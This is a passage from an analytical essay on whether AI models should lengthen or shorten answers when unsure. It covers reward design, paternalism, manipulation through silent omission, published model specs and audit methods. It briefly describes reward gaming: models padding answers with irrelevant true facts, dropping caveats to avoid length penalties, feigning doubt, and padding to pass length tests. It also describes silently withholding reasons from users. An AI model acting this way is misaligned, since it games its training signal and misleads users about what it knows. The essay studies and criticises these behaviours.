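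Rewarding a model for detail leads to padding if any true statement counts as detail. Early in their work, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The row in the table above with $\lambda = 0.01$ and no quality term shows the same problem on a larger scale. It has the highest precision of all, yet the judge preferred its answers only 37 per cent of the time.

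A quality term reduces the padding but may not remove it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several training methods and found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers. One reward included a relevance term but still rose with the number of such claims, because its factuality term outweighed the relevance term. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to check each sentence against the question alone and discard those that are trivially true.

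Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model only for relevant detail that it can be expected to know. Before training, they have the model answer each question eight times and make a checklist of the important claims that Wikipedia supports. Training then rewards the model for covering the checklist and for making claims that a second model scores as likely to be true. Both rewards were necessary. On one set of questions, using only the reward for truth raised precision from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall, which measures how many supported facts an answer gives, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Combining the two rewards raised precision to 0.55 and recall to 0.68.

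Their reward also includes a length penalty, which could remove caveats that a reader needs. The penalty is zero up to 850 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at 2,048 tokens. Past 850 tokens, a 30-token caveat lowers the reward by about 0.025 and adds nothing to the checklist score. Covering one more fact on a typical checklist of 11 raises the reward by about 0.023. A model that has to save space would therefore get a higher reward by dropping "I could not confirm the dose" than by dropping a sentence that covers two checklist facts. This follows from the formula, and Li and colleagues did not measure what happened to caveats. The effect was probably small in their experiment, since responses settled at around 700 tokens, but a developer who starts the penalty at a shorter length should exempt statements of doubt from the token count.

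### Rewarding what the reader believes

All these rewards score the text itself, whereas *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewards the text's effect on a reader. A model based on Llama 2 7B writes a paragraph on the subject of a trivia question. A simulated reader then sees the question and, using only the paragraph, gives each possible answer a probability. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the right answer. This is another proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its text leads the reader to the correct probabilities.

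Before this stage, the researchers taught the model to express doubt. They drew many paragraphs on each subject from the original model, had a stronger model merge them into one, and attached a confidence to each claim based on how often it appeared in the originals. Simulated and human readers formed better-calibrated beliefs from the finished model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only for correctness, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies.

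The model can still be wrong when it hedges. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. Band and colleagues also note that some of the higher accuracy in biographies came from less precise claims. They told both kinds of reader to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment is weak evidence about readers who skim past a hedge or find a long explanation persuasive.

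This kind of reward does, however, pay for alternatives when the model is unsure. Suppose a doctor wants a diagnosis, and the model gives condition A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Assume that the reader gives 1 per cent to any condition that the text does not mention. If the text mentions only A, with 60 per cent confidence, the expected reward is

$$0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.01 \approx -2.15$$

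If the model lists all three with their probabilities, the expected reward rises by 1.25 to −0.90. If it is instead 97 per cent sure of A and gives B the other 3 per cent, mentioning B adds only 0.03.

### A proposal for lengthen-when-unsure training

The diagnosis example suggests how a developer might train a lengthen-when-unsure policy. What follows is a proposal, not a tested method. It subtracts the cost of reading and the harm of false side details from the reward for the reader's forecast:

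$$R = \ln f(y) - k\,w - h\,m$$

Here $f(y)$ is the probability that the reader gives to the right answer after reading, $w$ is the number of words, $m$ is the number of false side details, and $k$ and $h$ are the penalties for each word and each false detail. If $k$ is 0.005, an alternative that takes 20 words adds a penalty of 0.1. The unsure model should then list B and C, because the benefit is well above the combined penalty of 0.2, but the confident model should leave B out. As in the houseplant example, doubt about the main conclusion makes the answer longer, while doubt about a side detail makes it shorter.

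The reward should not increase directly with length or expressions of doubt. If it increased with every word written at low confidence, the model could get a higher reward by claiming to be unsure about easy questions, or by inventing doubts like those GPT-3.5 produced about the two carts.

A simulated reader that takes every stated percentage at face value would overrate long, doubtful answers, because real readers tend to become more confident when an explanation is longer. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more realistic simulated reader. It trains the reader on decisions that people made after reading explanations, then rewards new explanations according to how likely a person is to choose the correct action. To train a model to write longer answers when it is unsure, the data should include many wrong answers with persuasive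 explanations, so that the model earns a reward for reasons and checks that lead people to reject a mistake.

Under the proposed reward, a confident model would also learn to omit explanations, even when a student has asked for one, because they barely change the reader's forecast. The training questions would therefore need to include requests for explanations, with a separate reward for fulfilling them at any level of confidence.

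## Arguments about honesty, paternalism and the user's choice

A developer who trains an assistant to write less when it is unsure also decides which of its reasons users see. Even if this improved people's judgments on average, some users would object that nobody had asked them. Users could make a similar complaint about long, cautious answers. Both objections depend on why the assistant omits or includes something, and on whether the user can tell.

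### Withholding reasons for the user's own good

Suppose a patient asks a doctor about a swollen toe. The doctor thinks gout is slightly more likely than an injury and could explain why, but has read that patients trust an opinion more when it comes with reasons, and so says only, "I'm not sure, perhaps gout." The patient later finds out that the doctor had reasons and asks why the doctor didn't share them. The truthful answer is that the explanation might have convinced the patient. Most patients would resent that, even if the doctor was right about how reasons affect trust.

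Shortening answers when unsure is paternalistic if the aim is to stop users trusting doubtful answers too much. The worry is reasonable, since longer explanations made readers more confident in both right and wrong answers. But the assistant is withholding relevant considerations that the user would probably want, because of a prediction about how the user will react. Users can reject a weak argument if they see it, but if the assistant leaves it out, they may not know there was anything to assess.

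Leaving out explanations when the assistant is unsure also withholds reasons from people who would have been right to believe them. If a well-calibrated assistant gives 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence, about 60 of them are right. Leaving out the explanations to protect readers from the 40 or so wrong answers means that the correct answers lose their explanations too.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed this kind of practice in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), where "epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief. He starts from the principle that someone who controls the evidence on a question should pass on everything relevant if doing so is easy. He then points to respectable institutions that break it. American judges, for example, can keep relevant evidence from a jury if the risk that it will mislead the jurors greatly outweighs its value. Jurors who hear about a defendant's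 earlier crimes may give them too much weight. Goldman calls it paternalistic when people who control communication substitute their own judgment for the audience's to help the audience reach true beliefs. He thinks this is sometimes acceptable, depending on factors such as the controller's expertise and whether the audience has other sources.

The comparison with juries only partly supports the developer. The rules of evidence are public, and lawyers for both sides can argue about what the jury should hear, but nobody argues on behalf of a chatbot's user. Jurors also decide someone else's fate, whereas the user is usually deciding something about their own life. On the other hand, a juror must not look things up, while the user can search the web or ask the assistant to say more.

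Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gives a stricter definition in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He calls a practice epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what they know or believe. By this definition, a developer who shortens answers to save computing costs is not being paternalistic, and neither is one whose users have chosen short answers in a settings menu. It is less clear whether a short answer interferes with anyone's inquiry. The user can ask for more, so a short answer slows the inquiry without blocking it, but a user who doesn't know that the assistant has more to say has little reason to ask.

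Ahlstrom-Vij defends some paternalism because people overestimate their own objectivity. People who think they are unbiased won't volunteer for protection against bias. He would allow an interference under two conditions. The epistemic reasons for it must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and the evidence must make it highly likely that the interference leaves some people better informed and nobody worse informed.

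The evidence for withholding explanations does not meet the demanding second condition. Explanations helped some readers in the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues. Those readers would be worse off without them, and so would a student who wanted to understand the subject. So a developer cannot yet justify withholding explanations, even by the standard of a philosopher who defends epistemic paternalism.

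### Replies to the objection

A developer could reply that they cannot avoid influencing readers, because every answer has to have some length. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who study how the presentation of choices affects people, made a similar argument about cafeterias, where someone has to put the food in some order and that order affects what people take.

That is true, but a developer who has to choose a default can still choose a better or worse one. Giving an answer of 100 words because most people who ask that question want about that many follows the users' wishes, while cutting it to ten words because the user might believe the other 90 overrides those wishes.

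Thaler and Sunstein also want people to be able to opt out easily, and a user can opt out of a short answer by asking "why?" Short answers do seem to prompt users to ask, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found. A short default is therefore easier to defend if the assistant gives its full reasons on request, but much harder if it shortens the second answer too because it is still unsure.

Another reply is that leaving out what you don't know is ordinary honesty. A historian who cannot remember the year of a battle writes about the battle without the year, and nobody calls this paternalism. This reply justifies leaving out doubtful claims better than it justifies leaving out the reasons for them. An assistant can be unsure of a conclusion and still have evidence that makes it 60 per cent likely. It could report that evidence truthfully, so honesty does not require leaving it out.

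Some apparent reasoning, such as GPT-3.5's made-up doubts about the two carts, is not evidence. A user loses little when the assistant leaves it out. But honesty is then a reason to leave it out even when the assistant is 95 per cent confident.

The developer might also turn the objection around by arguing that cutting persuasive padding, which is partly a product of training on human ratings, removes an influence users never chose. This is a convincing argument against padding, but padding can influence people however confident the assistant is, so the argument supports concise answers in general. It gives the developer a reason to start with the doubtful answers, where misplaced trust does the most harm, but no reason to remove sources, counterarguments or ways to check the conclusion.

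### Omitted claims, omitted reasons and silent signals

The paternalism objection is weak when an assistant leaves out a claim because it doubts the claim. If it is only 40 per cent sure that a medicine causes headaches, it omits the claim because it lacks adequate evidence, not because of how the reader might react. The remaining danger is that readers will think the list of side effects is complete, which a short note about the omission can prevent.

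Giving a doubtful conclusion without the reasons for it is much more serious, because the user has less to go on in deciding whether to accept it. Offering to explain would meet most of this objection. "I can explain why if you like" adds seven words and leaves the decision with the user, although some users will not take up the offer.

A short answer can also signal doubt. A developer who finds that readers trust ten-word answers less than 100-word ones may shorten doubtful answers for that reason without telling anyone. This raises the problem of manipulation, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum analyse in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They distinguish it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly takes away acceptable choices. In their account, manipulation is intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make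 decisions. An influence is hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

Silent shortening comes close to this definition of manipulation. The developer intends to lower the user's trust and relies on a habit of judging answers by their length. A user who sees only the short answer cannot compare it with the long one, and will probably mistake the lower trust for their own judgment. The developer's good motive does not settle whether the practice is wrong, because on this account manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their own decision-making, even when they end up better off.

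Using short answers to signal doubt differs from typical manipulation in that it does not need to be secret. Readers can interpret a short answer correctly only if they know the policy, so announcing it would make the signal more useful, and the developer has no good reason to hide it. But the assistant could simply say "I am not sure", which readers would understand without having the policy explained to them.

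A rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how it wants its models to behave, suggests how much notice users should get. In an example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), an app's developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should say that it cannot answer in miles before it gives the distance in kilometres, and OpenAI counts a reply without that remark as misleading. More generally, when instructions materially alter a reply, the assistant should not leave the user with a false impression by following them silently, unless they are explicitly confidential. OpenAI wrote this about instructions, but the reasoning also applies to a habit learned in training. If a user would take a shortened answer for a complete one, the assistant should say in the answer that it has left something out,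 because a notice on a help page would reach few of the people affected.

### The objection to longer answers

Giving longer answers when the assistant is unsure can also be paternalistic. Someone who asks which bus to take, and gets three possible routes with reasons to doubt each, is given material they did not request because the developer thinks it is good for them. They can skip it, so the interference is mild, but the reading time adds up. A 60-word caveat on each of 20 answers a day comes to 1,200 words, or five minutes of reading at 240 words a minute.

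Caveats may also protect the developer more than the reader. A company whose assistant begins every legal answer with "I am not a lawyer" can point to that sentence if something goes wrong. The reader learns nothing from it about this particular answer. Suppose that 20 per cent of an assistant's answers are wrong. If all of them carry the same warning, an answer with a warning has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, as the reader could have assumed without it. Now suppose that the assistant warns only about the 30 per cent of answers it is unsure of, and that half of these are wrong. The chance of a mistake is then 50 per cent with a warning and about 7 per cent without one:

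$$\frac{0.20 - 0.30 \times 0.5}{0.70} \approx 0.07$$

A useful caveat varies with the assistant's confidence, unlike ChatGPT's general notice to check important facts, which is the same whatever the model has written.

A cautious answer is sometimes longer because it is more useful. In an example from the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks, "should I buy Acme stock?" OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says only that it is not a licensed adviser and that investments depend on a person's goals. In the reply OpenAI accepts, the assistant also declines to give direct advice, but it adds that broad index funds suit most people better than single shares, and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. This reply is longer, and most of the extra words help the user decide.

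The remaining objection is that a long answer can persuade by its length even when it is full of hedges, as the experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests. This objection applies more to adding evidence for the assistant's own conclusion than to adding opposing arguments, which seem to make readers accept fewer wrong answers.

### Stating doubt in words

If the length of an answer doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence, the user decides how much to read and the assistant states its doubt openly. A sentence such as "I am not sure whether the notice period is 30 or 60 days" tells the user which part of the answer is doubtful, so they can ask about it. If the assistant left out a paragraph instead, the user wouldn't know what to ask about. The user can also understand the sentence without knowing the assistant's policy on length. The assistant doesn't withhold reasons because people might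 believe them, and it doesn't force extra text on someone who wants a quick reply.

Adding a hedge to a persuasive explanation may not be enough, because readers may discount the hedge. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, signs of low confidence barely changed how accurate people thought an answer was. Suppose someone acts on advice when they are at least 70 per cent confident in it. A persuasive explanation raises their confidence to 85 per cent and a hedge lowers it to 75, so they act, although the model's own confidence is only 50. Every sentence the assistant wrote was honest, but the reader is still far too confident. A developer who can foresee this has not done enough by including a hedge, so there is again an argument for removing the explanation.

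Before doing that, the developer should try a better hedge, such as an opening sentence that matches the model's confidence. Matched wording helped readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The assistant could also name the uncertain step and explain how to settle it. This makes the answer slightly longer, but the policy allows it because the extra words state the doubt rather than add support for the conclusion.

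Developers can also let each user choose whether an unsure assistant gives a short answer, the usual explanation, or arguments on both sides. Someone who picks the short answer has been part of the decision, so Ahlstrom-Vij's definition of paternalism no longer applies. His point about overconfidence still applies, because people may choose badly, just as Palod and colleagues' participants liked the one-sided explanations that misled them. Giving users the choice would probably make some of them less accurate. I think this is a reason to describe the options honestly rather than take the choice away. The description could mention, for example, that long explanations can make a weak answer sound stronger.

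### When the user asks for full detail

Suppose a user writes that they get dizzy and cannot see when they stand up quickly. They started taking a blood-pressure tablet last month, and they want a full explanation. OpenAI used a simpler version of this question in its 2025 Model Spec. It rejected the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical term for a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing, and accepted one that explained the drop, listed common causes and described when to see a doctor.

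In the extended case, the model is almost certain about the drop in blood pressure but unsure of the cause. It assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the new tablet, 25 per cent to dehydration, 10 per cent to a heart problem and 5 per cent to something else.

Under a shorten-when-unsure policy, the user might get "I am not sure, but it may be the new tablet. Ask your doctor." This reply is honest about its doubt, but it ignores the request without saying so. It doesn't mention the heart, and it might lead a worried reader to stop taking the tablet, which can be dangerous. The developer could sensibly let explicit requests override the policy, but that would mean giving it up wherever the user's wishes are clearest.

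An assistant that gives longer answers when unsure would describe all three causes and the signs of each, such as dizziness a few hours after a dose, or a racing heart. It would suggest measuring blood pressure lying down and again within three minutes of standing up. A fall of at least 20 points in the upper number would confirm that blood pressure drops on standing, but not why. The assistant would also advise the user to talk to the prescriber before stopping the tablet and to get urgent help for fainting or chest pain. Since the user asked for detail, the objection that long answers burden the reader hardly applies. The policy goes wrong when the assistant is confident. If it were 97 per cent sure that the tablet was responsible, it would explain less, even though the user had asked for just as much detail.

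With confidence-independent length, the user gets a full explanation whether or not the assistant is sure, but the developer still has to decide what goes into it. If the assistant simply put "I am about 60 per cent sure" in front of the answer it would have given when sure, it might spend 300 words on how the tablet lowers blood pressure and none on the heart. It would do better to use some of that space for the other causes. The length would still depend only on the request, but the assistant's doubt would affect what the answer covers. For this question, the result would look much like the answer under lengthen-when-unsure.

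Silent omissions are also worse when a user has asked for everything, because that user will assume the answer contains whatever the assistant could offer. If the assistant thinks the tablet causes dizziness in one patient in 20 but is only 40 per cent sure of the figure, it should leave the number out and say that it has no reliable one.

### What developers have published

None of the three companies discussed here has announced a rule that ties an answer's length to the model's confidence. OpenAI has treated length and doubt separately from the start. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces the default behaviours from the original version, which list "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" as different items.

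OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the company retired most of its detailed style guidance, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. If style includes length, this approach is closest to confidence-independent length, since the user's preferences would set the length and the model would disclose its doubt.

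The new version also addresses paternalism. OpenAI warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. By the same reasoning, an assistant may warn a reader that an explanation sounds more certain than it is, but should not quietly remove the explanation.

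Other parts of OpenAI's Model Spec support the user who asks for full detail. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Someone who usually likes short answers should therefore get a long one when they ask for it. In unclear or sensitive cases, the model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently. These rules are about memory and context, so applying them to a model's confidence goes beyond what they cover.

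In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and deciding how much to explain when unsure appears to be one of these situations. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A user who wants a long explanation of a doubtful diagnosis would make a harder example. The Model Spec is also a statement of aims, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

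Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies even more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should share relevant information by default and avoid needless caveats, which counts against both withholding reasons and overloading the reader with warnings. It should not give a weaker answer while pretending to do its best. To detect manipulation, Anthropic suggests that Claude consider whether it would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. An assistant that shortens its answers when it is unsure could pass this test by telling the user, but doing so silently would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the document.

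Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, is a 37-page document meant to keep humans in control of superintelligence and to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Those aims do not determine how long an answer should be. Microsoft has opened the draft to public consultation, and OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with its new Spec, so users who want a say in how assistants handle doubt can propose a rule to both companies.

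## How to check whether an assistant follows such a policy and whether it helps

A company's published rules describe how it wants its assistant to behave, but finding out how the length of the assistant's answers actually changes when it is unsure requires measurement. An audit needs four tests, most of which an outsider can run through an ordinary chat window.

### The four tests

| Test | Data | Measure | What an outsider can do |
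|---|---|---|---|
| Does length follow confidence? | Several hundred questions of known types, each with an ordinary answer and a confidence score | Difference in words, claims and granularity between sure and unsure answers to the same type of question | Ask each question 20 times for a bare answer, and use the share that agree as the confidence score |
| Does confidence follow correctness? | The same questions with checked reference answers | Calibration error and discrimination | Use the same share, or ask the assistant for a percentage |
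| Do readers judge the answers better? | Readers' estimates of the probability that each answer is right | Calibration error and discrimination of those estimates | Run the whole test |
| Does the assistant obey requests about length? | Questions it is sure of and unsure of, each with several length requests | Deviation from the requested length, and share of the requested content | Run the whole test |

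Ellinger and Groh used 20 samples per question to build their training examples, which is also a reasonable number for an audit. If a model would give the same answer half the time, the measured share of that answer in 20 samples has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With five samples, the error is about 22 points, which is too large to separate a fairly sure answer from a doubtful one. Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage takes less compute, but this fails for models that nearly always output the same number.

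The test on readers is fairly inexpensive. Steyvers and colleagues paid each participant 8 dollars for the multiple-choice version or 5 dollars for the trivia version, about 2,100 dollars in total for 301 people. Each person rated only 40 answers, too few to measure one person's calibration error reliably, so the researchers calculated calibration error for groups and discrimination for each person.

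### Why pooled averages mislead

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The assistant is unsure about 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones.

| Questions | When sure | When unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 answers of 100 words | 20 answers of 60 words |
| Hard | 20 answers of 300 words | 80 answers of 200 words |
| All | 140 words on average | 172 words on average |

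The bottom row comes from

$$\frac{80 \times 100 + 20 \times 300}{100} = 140 \qquad \frac{20 \times 60 + 80 \times 200}{100} = 172$$

The assistant writes less when it is unsure, on both easy and hard questions. An auditor who saw only these averages would conclude the opposite, because most of the unsure answers are to hard questions, which get long answers whether or not the assistant is sure.

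The remedy is to compare answers within each type of question and then average the differences. Unsure answers are 40 words shorter on easy questions and 100 words shorter on hard ones. There are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, so the average difference is 70 words.

The question types have to be narrow, because a type like "hard" might cover both tax law and chess openings, which need answers of different lengths. When Ellinger and Groh tested coarsening, they compared low-confidence with high-confidence answers only within the same model, dataset and kind of fact, such as who wrote a book. An auditor can split the types further and see whether the difference between low-confidence and high-confidence answers changes. If it keeps shrinking, differences between the questions probably explain what remains of it too.

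To measure how length itself affects accuracy and readers, which grouping cannot do, the auditor has to regenerate the same answer at several lengths, such as 30, 100 and 300 words, keeping the question, source material and conclusion the same. The difficulty of the question then cannot explain any difference between the versions. Sometimes a longer version will reach a different conclusion, and the auditor should report how often, because silently dropping those cases would remove the questions on which length matters most.

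### Scores that already contain length

The raw product of token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) shows this for translations by Llama 3.1 8B, although the longer translations were no worse. An auditor who used this product to measure confidence would find that long answers look unsure, and might wrongly report that the assistant writes more when it is unsure. The auditor can largely avoid this problem by asking for a bare answer of a few words to measure confidence and counting words in a separate, ordinary answer.

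The second test has a similar weakness if the method of marking answers also depends on length. Suppose ten answers are all correct, five short and five long. A marking program that counts words shared with a short reference answer may mark the long ones wrong, and the raw product of token probabilities gives them the lowest confidence. The audit would then show that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, even though all ten were right.

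Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this kind of distortion in practice. They combined eight measures of confidence with seven ways of marking answers, across four models and four sets of questions. Answer length did about as well as real confidence measures when a program marked answers by overlap with a reference, but came last when another language model marked them. Model judges also agreed best with human marks on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend model judges, but only after checking them against human marking on the task at hand.

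Another way to remove the effect of length is to compare answers of similar length. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model with the question. They prompted models to insert unsupported details into some answers, then matched supported and unsupported answers by approximate word count. After matching, discrimination between the two groups was 0.50 to 0.53 for length and 0.81 to 0.91 for a score that averages over tokens. Matching needs no assumption about how length and errors are related, but it discards answers that have no counterpart. It also suits only the second test, because length is the outcome being explained in the first.

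The high figures depended partly on the planted errors. The same score had an average discrimination of only 0.58 on 875 answers that people had labelled.

### Confident mistakes

An assistant can follow its policy exactly and still do harm, because it will sometimes be sure and wrong. Ansari and Agrahari found a related failure when they gave models only the top search result. In two combinations of model and dataset, discrimination fell to 0.29 and 0.20, well below chance, so the unsupported answers usually had the higher confidence. Adding a second passage brought discrimination back to about 0.75. An unsupported answer can still be correct, since a model may remember a true answer that the passage lacks, but it would mislead a user who expects the answer to come from the documents.

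Asking several models is not a complete safeguard. When Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 34 models the same report on each radiology question, the median share of models choosing the most popular answer rose from 85 to 97 per cent. On 11 of the 169 questions, more of the models agreed on a wrong answer than before. Models exposed to the same material can share its mistakes, so the second test needs reference answers that somebody has checked. It should also include questions about common misconceptions, where confident mistakes are most likely.

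Average lengths can hide wrong answers that the assistant was sure of. Suppose an assistant is sure of 700 answers, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and unsure of 300, of which 40 per cent are wrong. It writes 100 words when sure and 10 when unsure. Its right answers then average 81 words and its wrong ones 30, so the policy of shortening unsure answers appears to work. But 35 of the 155 wrong answers come with a full 100-word explanation, and readers who have learned to trust long answers will be least likely to question them. The auditor should therefore report length separately for four groups: sure and right, sure and wrong, unsure and right, and unsure and wrong.

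### Adjusting accuracy scores for length

If longer answers get lower accuracy scores, an auditor may want to correct for length before comparing policies. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) shows how much this correction matters. The same model answered 50 questions from the same documents under three instructions: to use one short sentence, to answer from the context, or to answer in detail with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 then scored each answer for faithfulness, the share of its claims that the documents support.

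| Instruction | Average tokens | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Levy and colleagues adjusted faithfulness scores for answer length. They fitted a line that predicts faithfulness from the logarithm of answer length, subtracted the prediction from each score, and added back the overall average. A verbose answer therefore gets credit for being more faithful than its length would predict. Concise answers scored 0.179 higher than verbose ones before the adjustment and 0.110 lower after it.

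They argue that concise answers have a mechanical advantage because they contain fewer claims that could fail, but faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported, so adding claims does not in itself lower it. If every claim has an 80 per cent chance of support, the expected share is 80 per cent at any length. The argument would hold if the score were the chance of an answer having no unsupported claims, which falls with every claim added. A lower share in long answers means either that the extra claims have less support or that the judge treats long answers more harshly.

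Adjusting faithfulness scores for length removes a real effect if the extra claims in longer answers have less support. Zhao and colleagues found such an effect in biographies, where precision fell after the first 100 words. A reader of a verbose answer still sees its unsupported claims, even if the answer scores well for its length. The adjustment also rests on a weak estimate. Among the concise answers, length had almost no correlation with faithfulness (−0.06), perhaps because their lengths varied little, yet the adjustment lowered their average by 0.109. The correlation was strong only among verbose answers (−0.46), where the longest answers may have gone to the questions with the least evidence, which would confuse length with difficulty as the pooled averages do.

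If the judge is too harsh on long answers, some correction is justified, and there is reason to suspect that it is. Levy and colleagues used RAGAS, a common automatic scoring tool. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied the same tool to 20 answers, with a different model as judge. None received full marks, not even the five that a person had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted advice, simple arithmetic and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. An audit that relied on this score would reward an assistant for hiding its doubts, because an answer with four supported claims and one such admission would score 0.8, and deleting the admission would raise the score to 1.

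An auditor can find out which explanation is right without fitting a line. The auditor can copy the concise answer's claims unchanged into the verbose answer and have the judge score them in both. If their scores drop in the longer text, the judge is biased. If they stay the same and only the added claims score badly, the raw score is the right one to report. People should also mark a sample of the claims, with a separate category for admissions of doubt. For an audit of length policies, counts of supported and unsupported claims are also better than a single percentage, because a reader may accept a few more errors in exchange for many more facts.

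### Requests about length

For the fourth test, ready-made questions exist. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes LIFEBench, a benchmark that combines 360 tasks with ten target lengths and three kinds of request ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), giving 10,800 items. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, measure how far an answer of $L$ words misses a target of $c$ words by $|L-c|/c$. An audit of length policies should drop the absolute value, because the direction matters:

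$$d = \frac{L - c}{c}$$

Suppose a user asks for 200 words. An assistant that writes 190 when sure and 120 when unsure falls 5 per cent short in the first case and 40 per cent short in the second, so it is cutting its answer because it is unsure, despite the request. If it writes 120 words in both cases, it is bad at following length requests but is not shortening its answers because it is unsure. Trouble with length requests is common enough that a check needs to rule it out. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested chatbots that advise patients on how urgently to seek care, reports that the medical model MedGemma needed further prompting to fit a phone screen even after the developers set a limit of 600 characters, while ChatGPT adapted more readily.

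Requests such as "explain fully" have no target number. For these, the auditor can write a checklist of what a full answer to each question should contain, such as the likely causes and when to see a doctor, and compare how much of it the assistant covers when sure and when unsure.

A model can also learn to pass a test of length without becoming more useful. The length reward in *LARFT* is one minus the deviation in length, with a minimum of zero, so 200 words of padding earn as much as 200 words of explanation. Answer quality rose slightly in those experiments, so the reward does not necessarily make answers worse. But if a developer rewarded equal word counts at every level of confidence to pass the first test, the model might fill its uncertain answers with restatements of the question. Those answers would then be as long as the confident ones but contain less explanation than before.

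Auditors can make this harder by keeping their questions secret and by counting reasons, claims and alternatives as well as words. They can also compare granularity, but only roughly. In Ellinger and Groh's study, two people agreed on which of two answers was finer-grained in 68 per cent of 200 pairs, and a model judge matched the labels they settled on after discussion in 73.5 per cent. The test on readers is the hardest to pass with padding, because padding doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

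### Users who get less

Even when an assistant applies the same length rule to every answer, some groups of users can get shorter answers than others. Suppose an assistant is unsure of 30 per cent of its answers in English and 60 per cent in Nepali, and writes 100 words when sure and 20 when unsure. English speakers get 76 words on average and Nepali speakers get 52. If it instead writes 20 words when sure and 100 when unsure, the averages are 44 for English and 68 for Nepali. The two groups get the same average length only if length does not depend on confidence.

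Some evidence suggests that speakers of less-covered languages already get shorter answers. Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, asked two Llama 3.1 models 54 school-level questions in 12 languages. The larger model's answers, measured after translation into English, were shorter in languages with fewer speakers (a correlation of 0.42). They were also less complete, with 97 per cent of the expected key terms appearing in English answers, 77 per cent in Hindi and 69 per cent in Hebrew. The researchers did not see the link with length in the smaller model, whose answers were generally short.

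Other studies do not show a consistent pattern. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) reports that four models wrote no more in Indian languages than in English, but one, Aya-Vision-8B, wrote 2.5 to 4 times as much. Length also varies between languages that models handle well. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude averaged 266 words in French and 205 in German on the same prompts. None of these studies measured confidence, so they cannot show whether doubt caused the differences.

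Measuring length in words and in tokens can give opposite results. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to five models in English and Norwegian. Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions had 20 per cent fewer words than English answers to English questions, but 31 per cent more tokens. Norwegian joins words into compounds, and the program that divides text into tokens cuts Norwegian into smaller pieces. When the models had to answer in English, they wrote 37 per cent fewer words if the question was in Norwegian rather than English. An audit across languages should therefore count claims, or translate all the answers into one language first.

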